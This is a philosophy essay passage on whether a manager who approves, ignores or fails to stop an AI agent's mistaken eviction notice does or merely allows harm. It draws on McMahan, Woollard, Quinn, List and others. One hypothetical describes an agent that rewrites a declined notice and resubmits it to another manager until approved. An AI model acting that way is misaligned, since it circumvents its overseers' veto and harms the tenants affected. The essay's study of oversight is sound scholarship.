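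*The Doctrine of Doing and Allowing I* answers the point about malice with two cases that share a motive. In both, a man removes a net that would have caught the jumper and uses it to save his wife, Violet, who is trapped at the top of another burning building. The net is his own in one case and the jumper's in the other, and he seems to do harm only when it is the jumper's. This is a good reply to Rickless, but ownership can't be all that matters. If the man moved his own net just to protect its expensive frame from the heat, many people would call it murder. The paper explains this by arguing that the difference between action and inaction also matters morally, so someone who merely allows harm by acting can still need a better excuse than someone who stood by.

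Jeff McMahan and Fiona Woollard hold that removing a barrier is sometimes doing harm and sometimes allowing it. Other philosophers put every case in a third category, though they disagree about what it is. Matthew Hanser calls it preventing people from being saved, and thinks it is no worse than allowing harm unless the resources the victim needs belong to someone other than the agent. Timothy Hall calls it denying resources, and thinks its moral status depends largely on who has a right to the resource, which isn't true of an ordinary killing or failure to rescue.

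Christian Barry and Gerhard Øverland call the third category enabling. They think a person enables harm when something the person did is relevant to it but no complete causal process links the two. They argue that people should sacrifice more to avoid doing harm than to avoid enabling it, and more to avoid enabling it than to avoid allowing it. If Dana's click enables harm, Dana should put more work into checking the arrears before clicking than before letting a veto window close, but less than before personally writing and posting an eviction notice. This middle standard sounds sensible for an office, whether or not one accepts the theory.

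### How ordinary people classify removals

In *Doing, Allowing, and Enabling Harm* (2014), Barry, Lindauer and Øverland tested whether non-philosophers also recognise a third category. They ran three online experiments, each with 240 Americans. Each person read one short case out of eight, so 30 people judged each case. In every case, a runaway cart injures a man called Tom. John pushes the cart (Push), fails to put a rock in its way (Stayback), takes away a rock that would have stopped it (Remove), or puts down a rock that stops Tom from escaping (Interpose). Each of these four scenarios had one version in which John knew what would happen and could easily have behaved differently, and another in which he didn't know and couldn't have been expected to know.

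The first group chose between "doing harm" and "allowing harm". The second group could also choose "enabling harm". The third group rated how much they agreed that John should compensate Tom, on a scale from 1 to 7.

| Case | "Allowing", out of two options | "Enabling", out of three options | Should compensate (mean, 1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Push, John knew | 17% | 13% | 6.17 |
| Push, John didn't know | 43% | 53% | 4.87 |
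| Remove, John knew | 37% | 37% | 5.87 |
| Remove, John didn't know | 80% | 63% | 2.50 |
| Interpose, John knew | 40% | 53% | 6.00 |
| Interpose, John didn't know | 60% | 77% | 2.60 |
| Stayback, John knew | 90% | 20% | 4.27 |
| Stayback, John didn't know | 93% | 17% | 2.63 |

When people had two options, their answers about Remove and Interpose fell between their answers about Push and Stayback. When they had three, "enabling" was the most common answer for both Remove and Interpose, although when John knowingly removed the rock, only one more person chose it than chose "doing". Barry and colleagues conclude that people draw a three-way distinction.

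The results support that conclusion less well than they first appear to. More than half of the people who read about an innocent push called it enabling, even though philosophers treat Push as the standard example of doing harm. Some participants may have used "enabling" to mean contributing to harm without being at fault. In later work, Barry and Øverland hold that judgements about Push don't change with what the person knew. But in the two-option experiment, the share who called Push "allowing" rose from 17 to 43 per cent when John was ignorant. The share for Remove rose more, from 37 to 80 per cent, so the two cases may differ only in degree.

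The compensation ratings are more useful for judging overseers. People thought John owed Tom about as much for removing the rock as for pushing the cart if he knew what would happen, but no more than for standing by if he couldn't have known. So they treated removal like doing or like allowing depending on what John knew, whereas Barry and Øverland's theory might suggest a fixed point between the two. Dana's case falls between the two versions, because Dana didn't know about the bank's error but could have found it by checking the statements. If people judge approval the way they judge Remove, how much they think Dana owes the tenant could depend heavily on how easy that check was.

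### McMahan's conditions and the gate

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's summary of McMahan's account in *Killing, letting die, and withdrawing aid* (1993), a person who removes a barrier merely allows harm if they provided the barrier and it is either not self-sustaining or not yet operative. Otherwise, they do harm. The firefighter's net is self-sustaining, but it isn't yet operative because the jumper hasn't landed in it. The firefighter who provided it can therefore move it to catch other people without doing harm. The enemy does harm by taking the net away because he didn't provide it.

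A software company wrote Dana's gate and the landlord switched it on, so it isn't obvious who provided it. But McMahan allows one person to act on behalf of another or as part of a team, which is why a second firefighter may move a colleague's net. Dana manages the flats for the landlord and so probably counts as a provider. If a court had ordered the landlord to install the gate after earlier mistakes, it would be much harder to say that Dana's side had provided it, and clicking would then count as doing harm whatever the answers to the other questions.

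The gate also seems to be self-sustaining, since under opt-in approval the letter stays a draft even while Dana is asleep or on vacation. The gate does run on the landlord's computers, so one could object that it depends on the landlord's continuing support. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises the same point about the gallows. If the trap door belongs to the hangman, the victim stays alive only through continued use of the hangman's property. The door might then not count as self-sustaining, and McMahan's account would imply that the hangman merely lets the victim die. A reading of "self-sustaining" that has this result is not much use for excusing Dana.

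Finally, the gate is operative, because the notice is already waiting there. On the most natural reading of McMahan's conditions, then, Dana does harm by clicking Approve, even though the landlord supplied the gate.

The result changes if Dana turns the gate off in advance. Suppose Dana switches off the approval requirement for all eviction notices on Monday, when the queue is empty, and the agent sends the mistaken one on Thursday. The gate wasn't holding anything back on Monday, so it was not yet operative, and McMahan's account implies that Dana merely allowed the harm. Approving one letter after reading it would then be harder to justify than waiving approval for every future letter unseen, which seems backwards. McMahan could reply that waiving approval puts far more people at risk, which is a separate reason against it. He also warned that a clearer view of the distinction may make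 the intuitions behind it seem "not so well grounded as one could wish", and this case looks like an example.

### Whether a waiting plan is already a threat

Rickless would classify the click as enabling only if a harmful sequence was already under way when Dana clicked. The jumper was falling before anyone touched the net, but the man on the gallows was not yet being hanged. The tenant seems closer to the man on the gallows, because nothing will happen to the tenant unless someone approves the draft.

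*Barry and Øverland on doing, allowing, and enabling harm* (Woollard 2019) discusses two cases from Barry and Øverland's book that show the same contrast. In Remove, a cart is rolling towards a rock when Sue takes the rock away. In Dislodge, the cart is standing at the top of a hill with a rock holding its wheel, and Sue takes the rock away. Barry and Øverland classify Remove as enabling but Dislodge as doing, because moving the rock in Dislodge releases stored energy that carries the cart down to its victim.

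An approval queue can resemble either case. While the agent is still working towards the gate, it is like the rolling cart, so turning the gate off resembles Remove. Once the agent has stopped to wait for an answer, it is more like a cart that has come to rest against the rock, so clicking Approve resembles Dislodge. On this comparison, Dana does harm in Approved, although an agent that has merely finished its draft might look very much like one that is still working.

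A more persistent agent would complicate this. Suppose that whenever Dana declines a notice, the agent rewrites it and submits it again an hour later to whichever manager is on duty. The tenant is then in danger whatever Dana does now, and approving the notice is more like removing a barrier than starting the harm. An unwelcome result is that an agent could make approval easier to justify just by resubmitting its proposals.

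A draft letter has no stored energy, but Woollard objects that Barry and Øverland rely too heavily on physical processes. She points out that a registrar pronouncing a couple married, a donation by internet banking and the enactment of a law can all be parts of an intact sequence. The registrar example suggests a better reason to think that Dana does more than remove a barrier. The registrar's words make the couple married. Similarly, if an eviction notice is valid under the landlord's rules only once a manager has approved it, Dana's click gives the letter an authority that the agent could not.

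Programmers could build the same approval step so that the click deletes a hold on the letter, or so that it adds an electronic signature that the mail system requires. Either way, Dana would see the same button and the tenant would get the same letter. It would be strange if Dana allowed the harm in the first version and did it in the second. Similarly, pulling the trigger on many guns fires the bullet by releasing a catch, yet nobody thinks that the shooter merely allows the death. To decide whether Dana did or allowed the harm, it seems better to look at what the organisation means by an approval than at how the code carries it out.

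The usual view that approving is doing rather than allowing is probably right when a finished proposal is awaiting a decision and cannot proceed without one. The view is weaker when the overseer turns off an approval step in advance, or when the agent would soon have got approval from someone else.

### Woollard's account and the right to a review

On Woollard's own account, which doesn't depend on energy, a person does harm when a fact about their behaviour is part of the sequence leading to the harm, and allows harm when the fact is only a condition for that sequence (Blair 2015, *Fiona Woollard, Doing and Allowing Harm*). A fact is part of the sequence only if it and every fact linking it to the harm are substantial. Positive facts, such as the fact that someone pushed a car, are substantial. Negative facts, such as the fact that no rock was in the way, usually aren't, unless they are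 contrary to what we normally presuppose.

This helps with Foot's actor, whose absence spoils the performance. We presuppose that actors turn up for their own shows, so the absence is substantial and the actor does harm. The man who usually refuels his neighbour's furnace is a harder case, because his neighbour also had every reason to expect him.

Blair objects that what people presuppose can change without changing what a person does. In a war where bombs regularly suck the oxygen from the air, nobody would be surprised by its absence, but the bomber would still be killing people. Similarly, if managers in one office never read their agent's proposals, nobody there presupposes that a proposal will be read. It would be odd if this widespread neglect helped turn the managers' failures from doing into allowing.

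Woollard adds a rule that the absence of a barrier counts as substantial if the barrier belongs to the victim, if it belongs to someone else who has legitimately allowed it to protect the victim, or if the victim has a claim to it that doesn't rest on need. In one of her examples, a boulder is rolling towards Victor, who is trapped, and a parked car stands in its way. Bob drives the car away. He does harm if the car is Victor's, but merely allows harm if it is his own. If Bob needs a car to reach a hospital after a snakebite, Woollard thinks he may take his own but not Victor's.

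This rule has a consequence for default-proceed that can be inferred from Woollard's account, though she does not state it. Suppose the tenant has a right that a person review any eviction notice before it goes out. The review is then a barrier to which the tenant has a claim, much as Victor has a claim to the car. If nobody carries it out, its absence may count as part of the sequence leading to the harm. Dana's silence in Missed would then be closer to doing harm, even though Dana never touched the keyboard. Tolerated would change less, because Dana did read the notice, and the right to a review does not guarantee a favourable one. A manager who never opens a notice could therefore be closer to doing harm than one who reads it and ignores it, which is the reverse of what one would naturally assume. Dana might still deserve more blame in Tolerated, since doing harm is different from being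 at fault.

The same right would matter when a manager clicks Approve without reading the proposal. Even if the click only removes a barrier, that barrier was there to protect the tenant, and the manager removes it without providing the review the tenant was owed. On Woollard's account, that looks like doing harm.

One objection is that the inference would also count parents who don't feed their children as doing harm, since children have a right to food, when in fact these parents allow it. Woollard's rule can partly answer this, because a child's claim to food arguably rests on need, while the tenant's claim to a review does not, since even a tenant who really owed a year's rent would have it. Another difficulty is that Victor's car was already protecting him when Bob took it, whereas in Missed the review never took place. Failing to provide a protection seems less like doing harm than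 taking away an existing one does, even when the victim has a right to the protection.

In Europe, Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation, which restricts solely automated decisions, might give the tenant such a right. Its 2016 wording covers decisions that have legal effects on people or affect them in a similarly significant way, and an eviction notice would probably qualify. If Dana never opens the message, the whole decision seems to have been automated.

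However, the right doesn't apply if the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, if the law authorises it with suitable safeguards, or if the person has explicitly consented. A landlord might cite the tenancy agreement, though it would be hard to show that sending the letter unread was necessary. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the tenant can still obtain human intervention and contest the decision. But the tenant might have to ask for this after the letter arrives, in which case it wouldn't entitle them to Dana's attention before noon.

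Article 22 also imposes its duties on the organisation that controls the data, presumably the landlord here. If the missing review makes someone's silence part of the harmful sequence, it may be the landlord's silence more than Dana's. A landlord who gives one manager four hundred notices a day and a ten-minute veto window has made most of those reviews impossible.

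## Choosing not to stop a machine because one wants what it will do

Donagan's and Bennett's tests give the same result for Welcomed and Tolerated, since neither depends on what Dana was hoping for when noon passed. Quinn thought Dana's hopes could matter a great deal. On his view, someone who leaves a machine running because they want what it is about to do can be doing harm without moving.

### Two trains

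In Quinn's example Rescue III, you are on a train, on your way to save five people who will soon die. You have just taken over from the driver, and the train is on automatic control and will keep going unless you brake. Then you see a man trapped on the track ahead. If you stop to free him, you will reach the five too late, and if you do nothing, the train will kill him.

Quinn held that letting the train run on is wrong for the same reason that driving over the man would be wrong. You control the train, and you want it to go forward so that you can reach the five. He thought that control and intention together make for "a kind of complicity". You are having the train continue, not just failing to stop it, so its action counts as your contribution to the man's death.

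In Rescue IV, an explosion on the train has badly wounded five passengers. Stopping the train would be a complicated job, so you set it to run forward automatically and go back to treat them. You then learn that a man is trapped far ahead. Quinn thought you could stay with the wounded, because you don't need the train to move in order to save them. If the brakes came on by accident, you could still save them, whereas in Rescue III the same accident would prevent the rescue. In both cases, five others would die if you saved the trapped man, so the number of deaths can't explain why Quinn judged the cases differently.

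The equivalent accident for Dana would be a mail server crash at a minute to noon. In Welcomed, Dana would be annoyed and might well print and post the letter. In Tolerated, Dana wouldn't mind. By Quinn's test, then, Dana does harm in Welcomed and only allows it in Tolerated. If he is right, moving a company from opt-in approval to default-proceed doesn't mean that its keen managers merely allow harm, because most of those who would have clicked Approve now stay silent on purpose.

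Quinn also thought it made no difference whether you were the driver, had taken the driver's place, merely had access to the brake, or were standing beside the track with a device that stops trains. So his test would apply to Dana even if she hadn't set up the agent or given it any instructions, as long as she had a working Stop button and chose not to press it because she wanted what the agent would do.

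### What Dana has to want

The person must want what the machine does, but needn't want the harm it causes. Nobody in Rescue III wants the man dead, and you would be glad if he got free in time. Similarly, Dana can do harm in Welcomed without wanting anything bad to happen to a tenant who has paid. Dana only needs to want this letter to go to this flat.

Foot discussed a case with the other kind of intention, in which some people decide not to feed a starving beggar because medical researchers need corpses. They want the beggar to die, and Foot accepted that this intention helps to explain why they act wrongly. If Dana let a notice go out in order to frighten a tenant who had complained about the damp, Dana would be more like these people than like the passenger in Rescue III.

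Dana, unlike the passenger, doesn't know that anyone is on the track. This probably doesn't matter for Quinn's test. If fog had hidden the trapped man, the passenger would still have chosen to have the train continue, and the train would still have killed him. The passenger's ignorance would matter to whether they were to blame.

It is harder to say how much of a machine's behaviour a person must want. Quinn applied his account to a runaway trolley that will kill five people unless someone diverts it onto a side track, where it will kill one. He argued that a person who leaves the trolley alone to spare the one must intend it to continue past the junction, and so does harm to the five. Both choices would then be doing harm, and harming one person would be better than harming five. But this argument seems to fail the check he used in Rescue IV. Someone who wants to spare the one needs the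 trolley not to turn, but would be just as happy if it broke down a metre past the junction and never reached the five.

An AI agent often does many things in one run, so the same difficulty arises for Dana. Suppose the only Stop button halts everything, and Dana doesn't press it because the agent is halfway through matching the month's rents to the bank records. Dana wants the run to continue but would lose nothing if the eviction notice bounced. By Quinn's check, Dana merely allows the notice to go out. Now suppose the landlord wants forty notices sent by the end of the month, and Dana wants to reach that target. Dana may have no interest in this tenant but still wants this notice to go out, because it counts toward the forty.

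These cases would all look the same in a log of clicks. A separate Stop button for each action would help a little, since a person who could have stopped the notice alone can't say they only wanted the accounts finished. It still wouldn't separate Welcomed from Tolerated.

Quinn's test can also, awkwardly, demand a stronger justification from a careful manager than from an indifferent one. Two managers might each let the same eviction notice go out. If one studies the arrears, decides that eviction is right and wants it to happen, she does harm, which requires the stronger justification. If the other skims the proposal and doesn't care, he only allows it. Quinn could reply that the careful manager may also have a better justification, and that he never meant his distinction to measure blame. That is a fair defence of the theory, but an employer could hardly use the test as a rule for overseers,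 because managers would face a lower standard if they cared less.

### A log and a skidding car

Woollard (2023), in *The New Trolley Problem*, agrees with Quinn that people can do harm through objects while inactive, but doubts that control and intention determine when they do.

In her first counterexample, a log is rolling down a steep hill towards your enemy, and you could stop it by putting a large stone in its path. You want your enemy to be hurt, so you do nothing, and the log hits him. You may have acted very badly, but you don't seem to have done the harm. Wanting an object to hurt someone and being able to stop it is therefore not enough to count as doing the harm.

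Quinn might reply that you don't control the log and could only have blocked it, since a log, unlike a train, has no brakes. This reply has some force, but Quinn counted a person beside the track as having control of the train, and it isn't obvious why a lever beside a railway should give a different kind of power from a stone beside a hill. Perhaps the lever matters because someone built it to govern that train. But then control depends partly on what people have set a device up to do, not only on who could stop the object.

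Dana's Stop button is more like the lever than the stone, since it exists so that Dana can govern the agent. Suppose a visitor with an old grudge against the tenant notices the countdown on Dana's screen while Dana is out of the room. The visitor could press Stop but is pleased that the notice will be sent and leaves the button alone. Read literally, Quinn's test implies that the visitor does harm, because the visitor has control and the required intention. That seems wrong. The visitor behaves spitefully, but it would be strange to say the visitor had the notice sent. If we are readier to say this of Dana in Welcomed, the reason must lie partly in Dana's position and not only in Dana's wish.

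In Woollard's second counterexample, a car skids towards a pedestrian. The driver is distracted, or too frightened to swerve, and the car hits the pedestrian. The driver didn't want the car to keep going that way, but we would still say the driver did the harm. So it seems a person can do harm through an object without intending what it does.

This example is a little less clear than the log. The driver was driving until a moment earlier, and Quinn could say that driving makes the largest direct contribution to the injury. We could rule that out by supposing that the driver has only just taken over a moving car, as you took over the train in Rescue III. It still seems natural to say that the new driver hit the pedestrian, though perhaps less so if the old driver fainted and the new one grabbed the wheel only a second before.

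If Woollard is right about both examples, Quinn is wrong to draw the line between Welcomed and Tolerated. The log example suggests that Welcomed may not be a case of doing harm just because Dana wants the notice sent, and the skidding car suggests that Dana not caring may not be enough to make Tolerated a case of allowing harm.

### Car, employee or stranger

Woollard herself suggests that we count as doing what an object does when we are sufficiently identified with it. While someone is driving, we treat the car as an extension of the driver's body, so the driver does whatever the car does to a pedestrian. She thinks this may rest partly on a convention so familiar that we no longer notice it. In a shorter piece, *What, if any, harm can a self-driving car do?*, she adds that we can recognise who counts as doing what a vehicle does even if we can't explain the principles behind it.

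Nobody stands in quite that relation to a driverless car, and Woollard holds that the conventions for such machines are still unsettled. We might treat an owner, user or manufacturer as doing what the car does, or treat the car itself as if it were an agent, so that rules against doing harm apply to it even when no human counts as having done the harm. She regards either choice as a legitimate extension of existing morality. A claim not to be run over by a machine is meaningful and does not reach too far into other people's lives. People have no claim against rain or lightning, because a claim against the weather would be meaningless, and a claim that other people shield them from it would reach too far into those people's lives.

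Not every convention would do, however. Woollard describes a driverless car taking a dying passenger to hospital down a road too narrow for it to swerve, with a pedestrian trapped ahead. If the car stops, the passenger dies, and if it goes on, it crushes the pedestrian. She thinks it plainly ought to stop, and that the simplest explanation is that going on would be doing harm. A convention on which driverless cars only allow harm would make it hard to explain why the car ought to stop.

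How closely Dana is identified with the eviction agent depends on the arrangement in the office. Suppose the agent writes from Dana's account and signs with Dana's name, so the tenant naturally takes the letter to be from Dana. This makes the agent look rather like a car. But the use of someone's name and password can't be enough, because credentials show only who other people will think is acting, and they can be wrong. If a thief got hold of Dana's login and began sending notices while Dana watched, too frightened to intervene, nobody would say that Dana had sent them.

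A car also follows the wheel from moment to moment, whereas the agent can work all night unattended and make its own choices, like an employee. If a clerk prepares a letter and a supervisor sees it in the out-tray and leaves it there, we would normally say that the clerk sent the letter. We might add that the supervisor had it sent, particularly if the supervisor was glad to see it go. Employers often have to answer for what their clerks do, but that is because they employ them, and it doesn't show that the employers did it themselves. Here the employer is the landlord, and Dana is only the agent's supervisor.

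Sometimes the agent would be more like a stranger to Dana. The landlord's head office might run it under its own name and copy Dana in as a courtesy, with a Stop button that any of a dozen managers could use. Dana's silence would then be more like that of the visitor who saw the countdown, although Dana, unlike the visitor, has some role in the matter.

An agent that uses Dana's account seems most like an employee when it decides what to propose, and most like a car when it sends the letter at noon. Sending is the part Dana can stop. Offices also treat a letter in a manager's name as the manager's, whoever typed it. So there is a reasonable case that Dana sends the notice in both Tolerated and Welcomed, provided Dana has read it and knows it will go out in Dana's name. The case is much weaker in Missed, because a veto window can open and close while the overseer is asleep or away, whereas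 the distracted driver was at least in the driver's seat.

Companies will help settle these conventions and have an interest in the outcome. A landlord can easily put a manager's name on every automated letter. If the name alone made the manager the sender, the landlord could edit a template to change who had done the harm.

### If the machine is an agent too

The discussion so far has treated the AI agent as something a person might act through. Several philosophers think it can also act in a fuller sense, but they disagree widely about what that means for the person in charge.

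In *Attributing Agency to Automated Systems*, Sven Nyholm (2017) distinguishes levels of agency by what a system can do. At the lowest level, a system pursues a goal in response to its surroundings. At the next, it also follows rules, and at the level above that, it does both under an authority that can stop it or take over. Responsible agents can defend or revise their actions when others criticise them. Nyholm thinks that automated cars and military robots have supervised agency but not responsible agency.

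He compares such machines to small children. A child who plays with toys while a parent watches is acting alone, even though the parent could step in. But if the parent tells the child to rake the leaves and watches to make sure the job is done properly, the two are acting together, because the child is pursuing the parent's goal. An adult who plans a bank robbery and supervises a child who holds the gun is also acting together with the child, and the adult is responsible even though the child does most of the work.

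On this view, Dana and the agent send the notice together. Supervisors who are satisfied with the work usually say nothing, so Dana's silence is a normal way of supervising. Whether Dana is eager, as in Welcomed, or indifferent, as in Tolerated, makes little difference. Blocked is different because Nyholm's analysis covers only machines that people can control or at least stop, and Dana can't stop this one.

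Nyholm suggests asking who is supervising the machine, who can start or stop it, whose preferences it follows, who is best placed to watch it and who broadly understands how it works, rather than assuming that the nearest human is always responsible. Ownership and people's roles matter too. For the eviction agent, these questions have different answers. Dana can stop it, it follows the landlord's preferences, and the company that built it probably understands it best. Anyone who opened the statements could have seen the bank's error, and Dana could have opened them more easily than the software company.

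One might object that acting together requires partners who understand that they share an aim, and that current machines lack this understanding. The agent would then be an instrument, and Dana or the landlord would still be responsible, but in the way people are responsible for dangerous tools. A more serious difficulty is that Nyholm's account is about who is responsible, which doesn't settle who acted. For example, we can hold a parent responsible for a badly raked lawn without deciding whether the parent raked it.

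In *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, Christian List counts something as an intentional agent if it has states that represent how things are, states that set goals, and the ability to act on both. Companies and some AI systems can meet these conditions. List argues that an AI system above a certain level of autonomy is a new source of action, distinct from the people who designed, own or operate it. Similarly, parents help to make their children who they are, but we don't normally hold them responsible for what their adult children do.

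Nyholm's comparison is with a small child raking leaves, and List's is with a grown-up child. List holds that people are responsible for such a system's actions only if they knowingly and willingly helped to carry them out, as operators; authorised them, as an owner or regulator might; or designed the system or the policy it follows.

In Approved, Dana easily fits the first two roles. In Welcomed, Dana knows what is about to happen and is willing, so Dana might count as an operator, though one who does nothing. In Tolerated, it is doubtful that indifference amounts to willingness, so Dana's responsibility would have to come from having authorised the notice, which depends on whether silence can count as consent. In Missed, Dana seems to have played none of the roles on this occasion. The landlord may have authorised the whole system, but List allows that human responsibility can still fall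 short of what we would assign if a person had done the same thing, a shortfall he calls a responsibility gap.

List proposes that regulators allow autonomous systems in high-stakes settings only if the systems are fit to be held responsible, or if their legal representatives take on full responsibility. To be fit, a system would need to make moral judgements and respond to them, have the relevant information and control its choices. The eviction agent lacked the one fact that mattered, so even a version with excellent moral judgement might not have been to blame. *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence and Liability*, a reply to List, objects that requiring moral machines is too onerous, and that agreements to transfer responsibility can plausibly fill a responsibility gap only where there is an independent reason to hold the group responsible. If so, a clause in Dana's contract that makes Dana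 answerable for everything the agent sends would settle who pays, but would not make Dana responsible for the notice in Missed.

Frances Kamm focuses on the victim and argues, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, that a machine can violate a person's moral status just as a human being can. If the rule against doing harm is based on what victims are owed, it arguably applies to machines as it does to people, but if it is based on the agent's own point of view, it may not apply to a machine that has no experiences. A sceptic will say that something without duties can't violate anyone's rights. Woollard cites Talbot, Jenkins and Purves, who consider autonomous machines more like natural disasters than human agents.

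If Kamm is right, Dana let something treat the tenant in a way that nobody should be treated, which is more than failing to prevent bad luck like a burst pipe. This doesn't show that Dana did the harm, since a bystander who fails to stop a mugging has still only allowed it.

The usual reasons for leniency towards those who allow harm also apply to Dana but not to the machine. Woollard thinks people need permission to allow some harms because otherwise their bodies and belongings would always be at the service of others. That reason doesn't apply to an empty driverless car. In Geoff Keeling's example, a motorcyclist is skidding towards a crowd, and a driverless car could save the crowd only by driving into the motorcyclist. Keeling thinks it would be too demanding to require this. Woollard replies that, if it were permissible, requiring it of a car with nobody inside might not be too demanding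 on anyone. Programmers have to decide how the car will respond in any case, and programming it to intervene need not be more work than programming it to hold back.

The eviction agent is in a similar position, except that nobody would have to die. It would be a lot to ask Dana to check the bank's records before every noon deadline, including on days off. If the agent were required to check them instead, and to hold back any notice where the payments don't add up, Dana would only need to spend time on the notices it held back.

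## Overseers who started the system or have a duty to watch it

In most of the cases so far, Dana found the eviction agent already running. In many offices, though, the overseer will have switched the agent on, told it which tenants to look at and chosen the length of the veto window. Foot's verdict that silence only allows the harm might not hold for this overseer. Even an overseer who had no part in setting up the agent is usually employed partly to watch it, unlike a bystander.

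### The poisoned teapot

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adapts a case from the philosopher Jason Hanna. Someone put lethal poison in a teapot this morning. A man drinks from the pot at the same time every afternoon, and he will die unless the poisoner warns him now. Hanna points out that failing to warn him would be a failure to prevent this morning's act from becoming a killing, not itself a killing. In a related case from Ingmar Persson, a woman with her finger on a trigger feels a spasm coming. If she doesn't suppress it, the gun will go off and kill someone. Philosophers call both cases "letting oneself do harm."

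Dana can end up in the poisoner's position without malice. Suppose Dana started the agent on Monday and told it to send a notice to anyone whose records show arrears. At half past eleven on Thursday, the bank phones to say it credited one tenant's rent to the wrong account. That tenant's notice is due to go out at noon, and Dana does nothing to stop it.

Hanna finds that this kind of silence is harder to justify than merely allowing harm but easier to justify than doing harm. If the poisoner can either warn the one man or save five strangers from drowning, it seems the poisoner must warn the man. If failing to warn him were no harder to justify than merely allowing a death, the poisoner should save the five instead. Now suppose five people are about to drink the tea, and the poisoner can reach them in time only by driving over an unconscious person on a narrow mountain road. It seems wrong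 to do that. If failing to warn the five were as hard to justify as killing them, the poisoner should drive over the one person, because someone who has to kill either one person or five should kill the one.

The first comparison implies that Dana should stop the agent's one mistaken notice before phoning another landlord whose agent is about to send five. The second implies that Dana shouldn't write a false notice to one tenant, even if that were the only way to stop five of the agent's notices. The first verdict is less compelling for letters than for poison, perhaps because the poisoner sounds like a murderer and Dana made an ordinary business decision. But Unruh, in *Letting Climate Change*, argues that the intuition doesn't depend on malice. If someone had put the poison in the pot carelessly, or because it was the only safe place to hide it from a mad poisoner, they would still have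 to warn the man first.

Persson thinks these judgements create a dilemma. We can explain why the poisoner should warn the one man only by giving our own wrongdoing more weight than other people's, which Persson says has an air of "repulsive moral self-indulgence". We can explain why the poisoner may not drive over the person on the road only by giving what we do now more weight than what we did earlier, and Persson can't see why the present should matter so much. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Doing vs. Allowing Harm* (2025) summarises a further problem raised by Hanna. Arguments that letting oneself do harm is worse than allowing harm tend to imply that it is as bad as doing harm, while arguments that it is less bad than doing harm tend to imply that it is no worse than allowing harm.

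Unruh answers that people in these cases are relevant to the harm in two ways. The poisoner allows harm now by staying silent, and the silence determines whether the earlier poisoning counts as doing harm. She tentatively classifies the silence as a non-standard case of allowing. She rejects a separate category between doing and allowing because it would leave open how much harder such cases are to justify. She suggests that the silence is worse than a stranger's because we have special obligations to people we have wronged by putting them at risk. These obligations give our own victims priority over strangers but don't permit us to kill someone else to save them.

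Hanna had considered this explanation and rejected it because of cases where the person hasn't wronged anyone yet. A man whose medical condition will make him violent in his sleep ought to buy an expensive drug to prevent this, even if he could prevent more harm by giving the money to charity. Unruh replies that we can also owe something to people we can foresee wronging. Someone prone to drunk driving ought to book a cab before going out, even if the fare could have saved a life elsewhere.

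Unruh's explanation less clearly covers people who did nothing wrong. She thinks that if one of the victims had labelled a jar of arsenic as sugar, the person who innocently put it in the tea would still have to go back and warn them. That seems right, and it matters for Dana, since switching on a well-tested agent is usually reasonable. But it casts doubt on the idea that the obligation comes from having wronged someone. A simpler explanation would be that anyone who starts something risky has to deal with the danger once they know about it, even if they were not at fault for starting it.

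It is also unclear how strong this obligation is when the danger is uncertain. Unruh describes a poisoner who isn't sure whether the white powder they put in a teapot was arsenic or sugar, and who could either go back to the teapot or save five strangers known to have swallowed arsenic. She thinks people would let the poisoner go back even if the poisoner were only 75 per cent sure it was arsenic, though she admits it is hard to defend giving our own actions that much weight. Dana will seldom be close to 75 per cent sure that a particular notice is mistaken. If only one notice in a hundred is wrong, having started the agent gives Dana a reason to check a sample, but perhaps not to put every check ahead of other urgent work.

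### Undoing one's own intervention

Another of Hanna's cases fits automated systems well. In an office version, Dana's agent is about to send mistaken notices to five tenants, and Dana presses a button that cancels them but sends a mistaken notice to a sixth tenant. A second button would undo the first, sparing the sixth tenant but sending the original five notices. Hanna thinks defenders of the distinction between doing and allowing would require Dana to press the second button. It would be strange to forbid someone to start a harmful process but permit them to leave it running when they could easily stop it. Unruh replies that the five are now safe, and that pressing the second button would put them in danger again.

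Unruh adds a third button, which disables the second in advance. If people ought to reverse their wrong decisions, it seems they also ought not to make reversal impossible. This would count against an overseer who removes the Stop button before starting a run, even if every notice in that run turns out to be correct. But if people shouldn't press the second button, disabling it would do no harm. We can't use the distinction between doing and allowing to decide which view is right, because on either view Dana would be letting one of Dana's own earlier acts do harm.

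If Dana's predecessor switched the agent on, Dana isn't letting Dana's own earlier act do harm, but the landlord may be. Unruh argues that institutions can remain the same agent over time. A city council that bought cheap switchboards for its railway years ago, and keeps them even though they cause accidents, is letting itself do harm. A campaign group that had no part in buying the switchboards, but could have pressed the council to replace them, merely allows the harm. A landlord who replaces the manager every year still has the obligations that come from having started the agent.

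### Whether the agent's choices break the link

An AI agent, unlike poison, may choose which records to trust and whether to propose a reminder or an eviction. If List is right to compare a sufficiently autonomous agent to a grown-up child, these choices might relieve the person who switched it on of responsibility for the eviction notice.

In the Supreme Court judgment *Tindall and another v Chief Constable of Thames Valley Police*, Leggatt and Burrows (2024) explain that English negligence law distinguishes making matters worse from failing to protect someone. To apply the distinction, a court asks what would have happened if the defendant had never started the activity. In their example, a driver parks on a hill without applying the handbrake, and the car rolls down and hits another vehicle. The driver made matters worse, even though not applying the brake looks like a mere omission, because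 the driver was engaged in the whole activity of driving and there would have been no damage without it.

By this test, an overseer who started the agent can't separate staying silent at noon from the decision on Monday to start it. This is a counterfactual test like the ones Kagan and Howard-Snyder criticised, but it removes all of Dana's activity from the story, not just Dana's agency at noon. So it gives the same answer under opt-in approval and default-proceed. It could still give the wrong answer if another manager would have started the same agent on the same day.

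The agent's choices don't obviously change this answer. In general, people have a duty to take care not to create unreasonable and foreseeable risks of physical harm to others. Anyone who tells a program to evict tenants who are behind on rent can foresee that it will sometimes be wrong about who is behind. It would be much harder to foresee that an agent meant to collect rent would instead report tenants to the police. The link between an agent's behaviour and the person who started the agent seems to weaken as the behaviour becomes less foreseeable, but a choice the agent was built to make doesn't weaken it much.

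English law sometimes holds the person in control liable even when someone else's free choice directly causes the damage. Leggatt and Burrows mention *Dorset Yacht*, a case about prison officers and the young offenders in their custody. The offenders needed supervision because they could make choices. An overseer with real control over an unpredictable agent might have a similar duty, even without having started the agent. The analogy is weaker for the eviction notice, because these rules concern physical harm and the tenant might suffer only distress and expense. The rules would apply more directly to an agent that turned off the heating.

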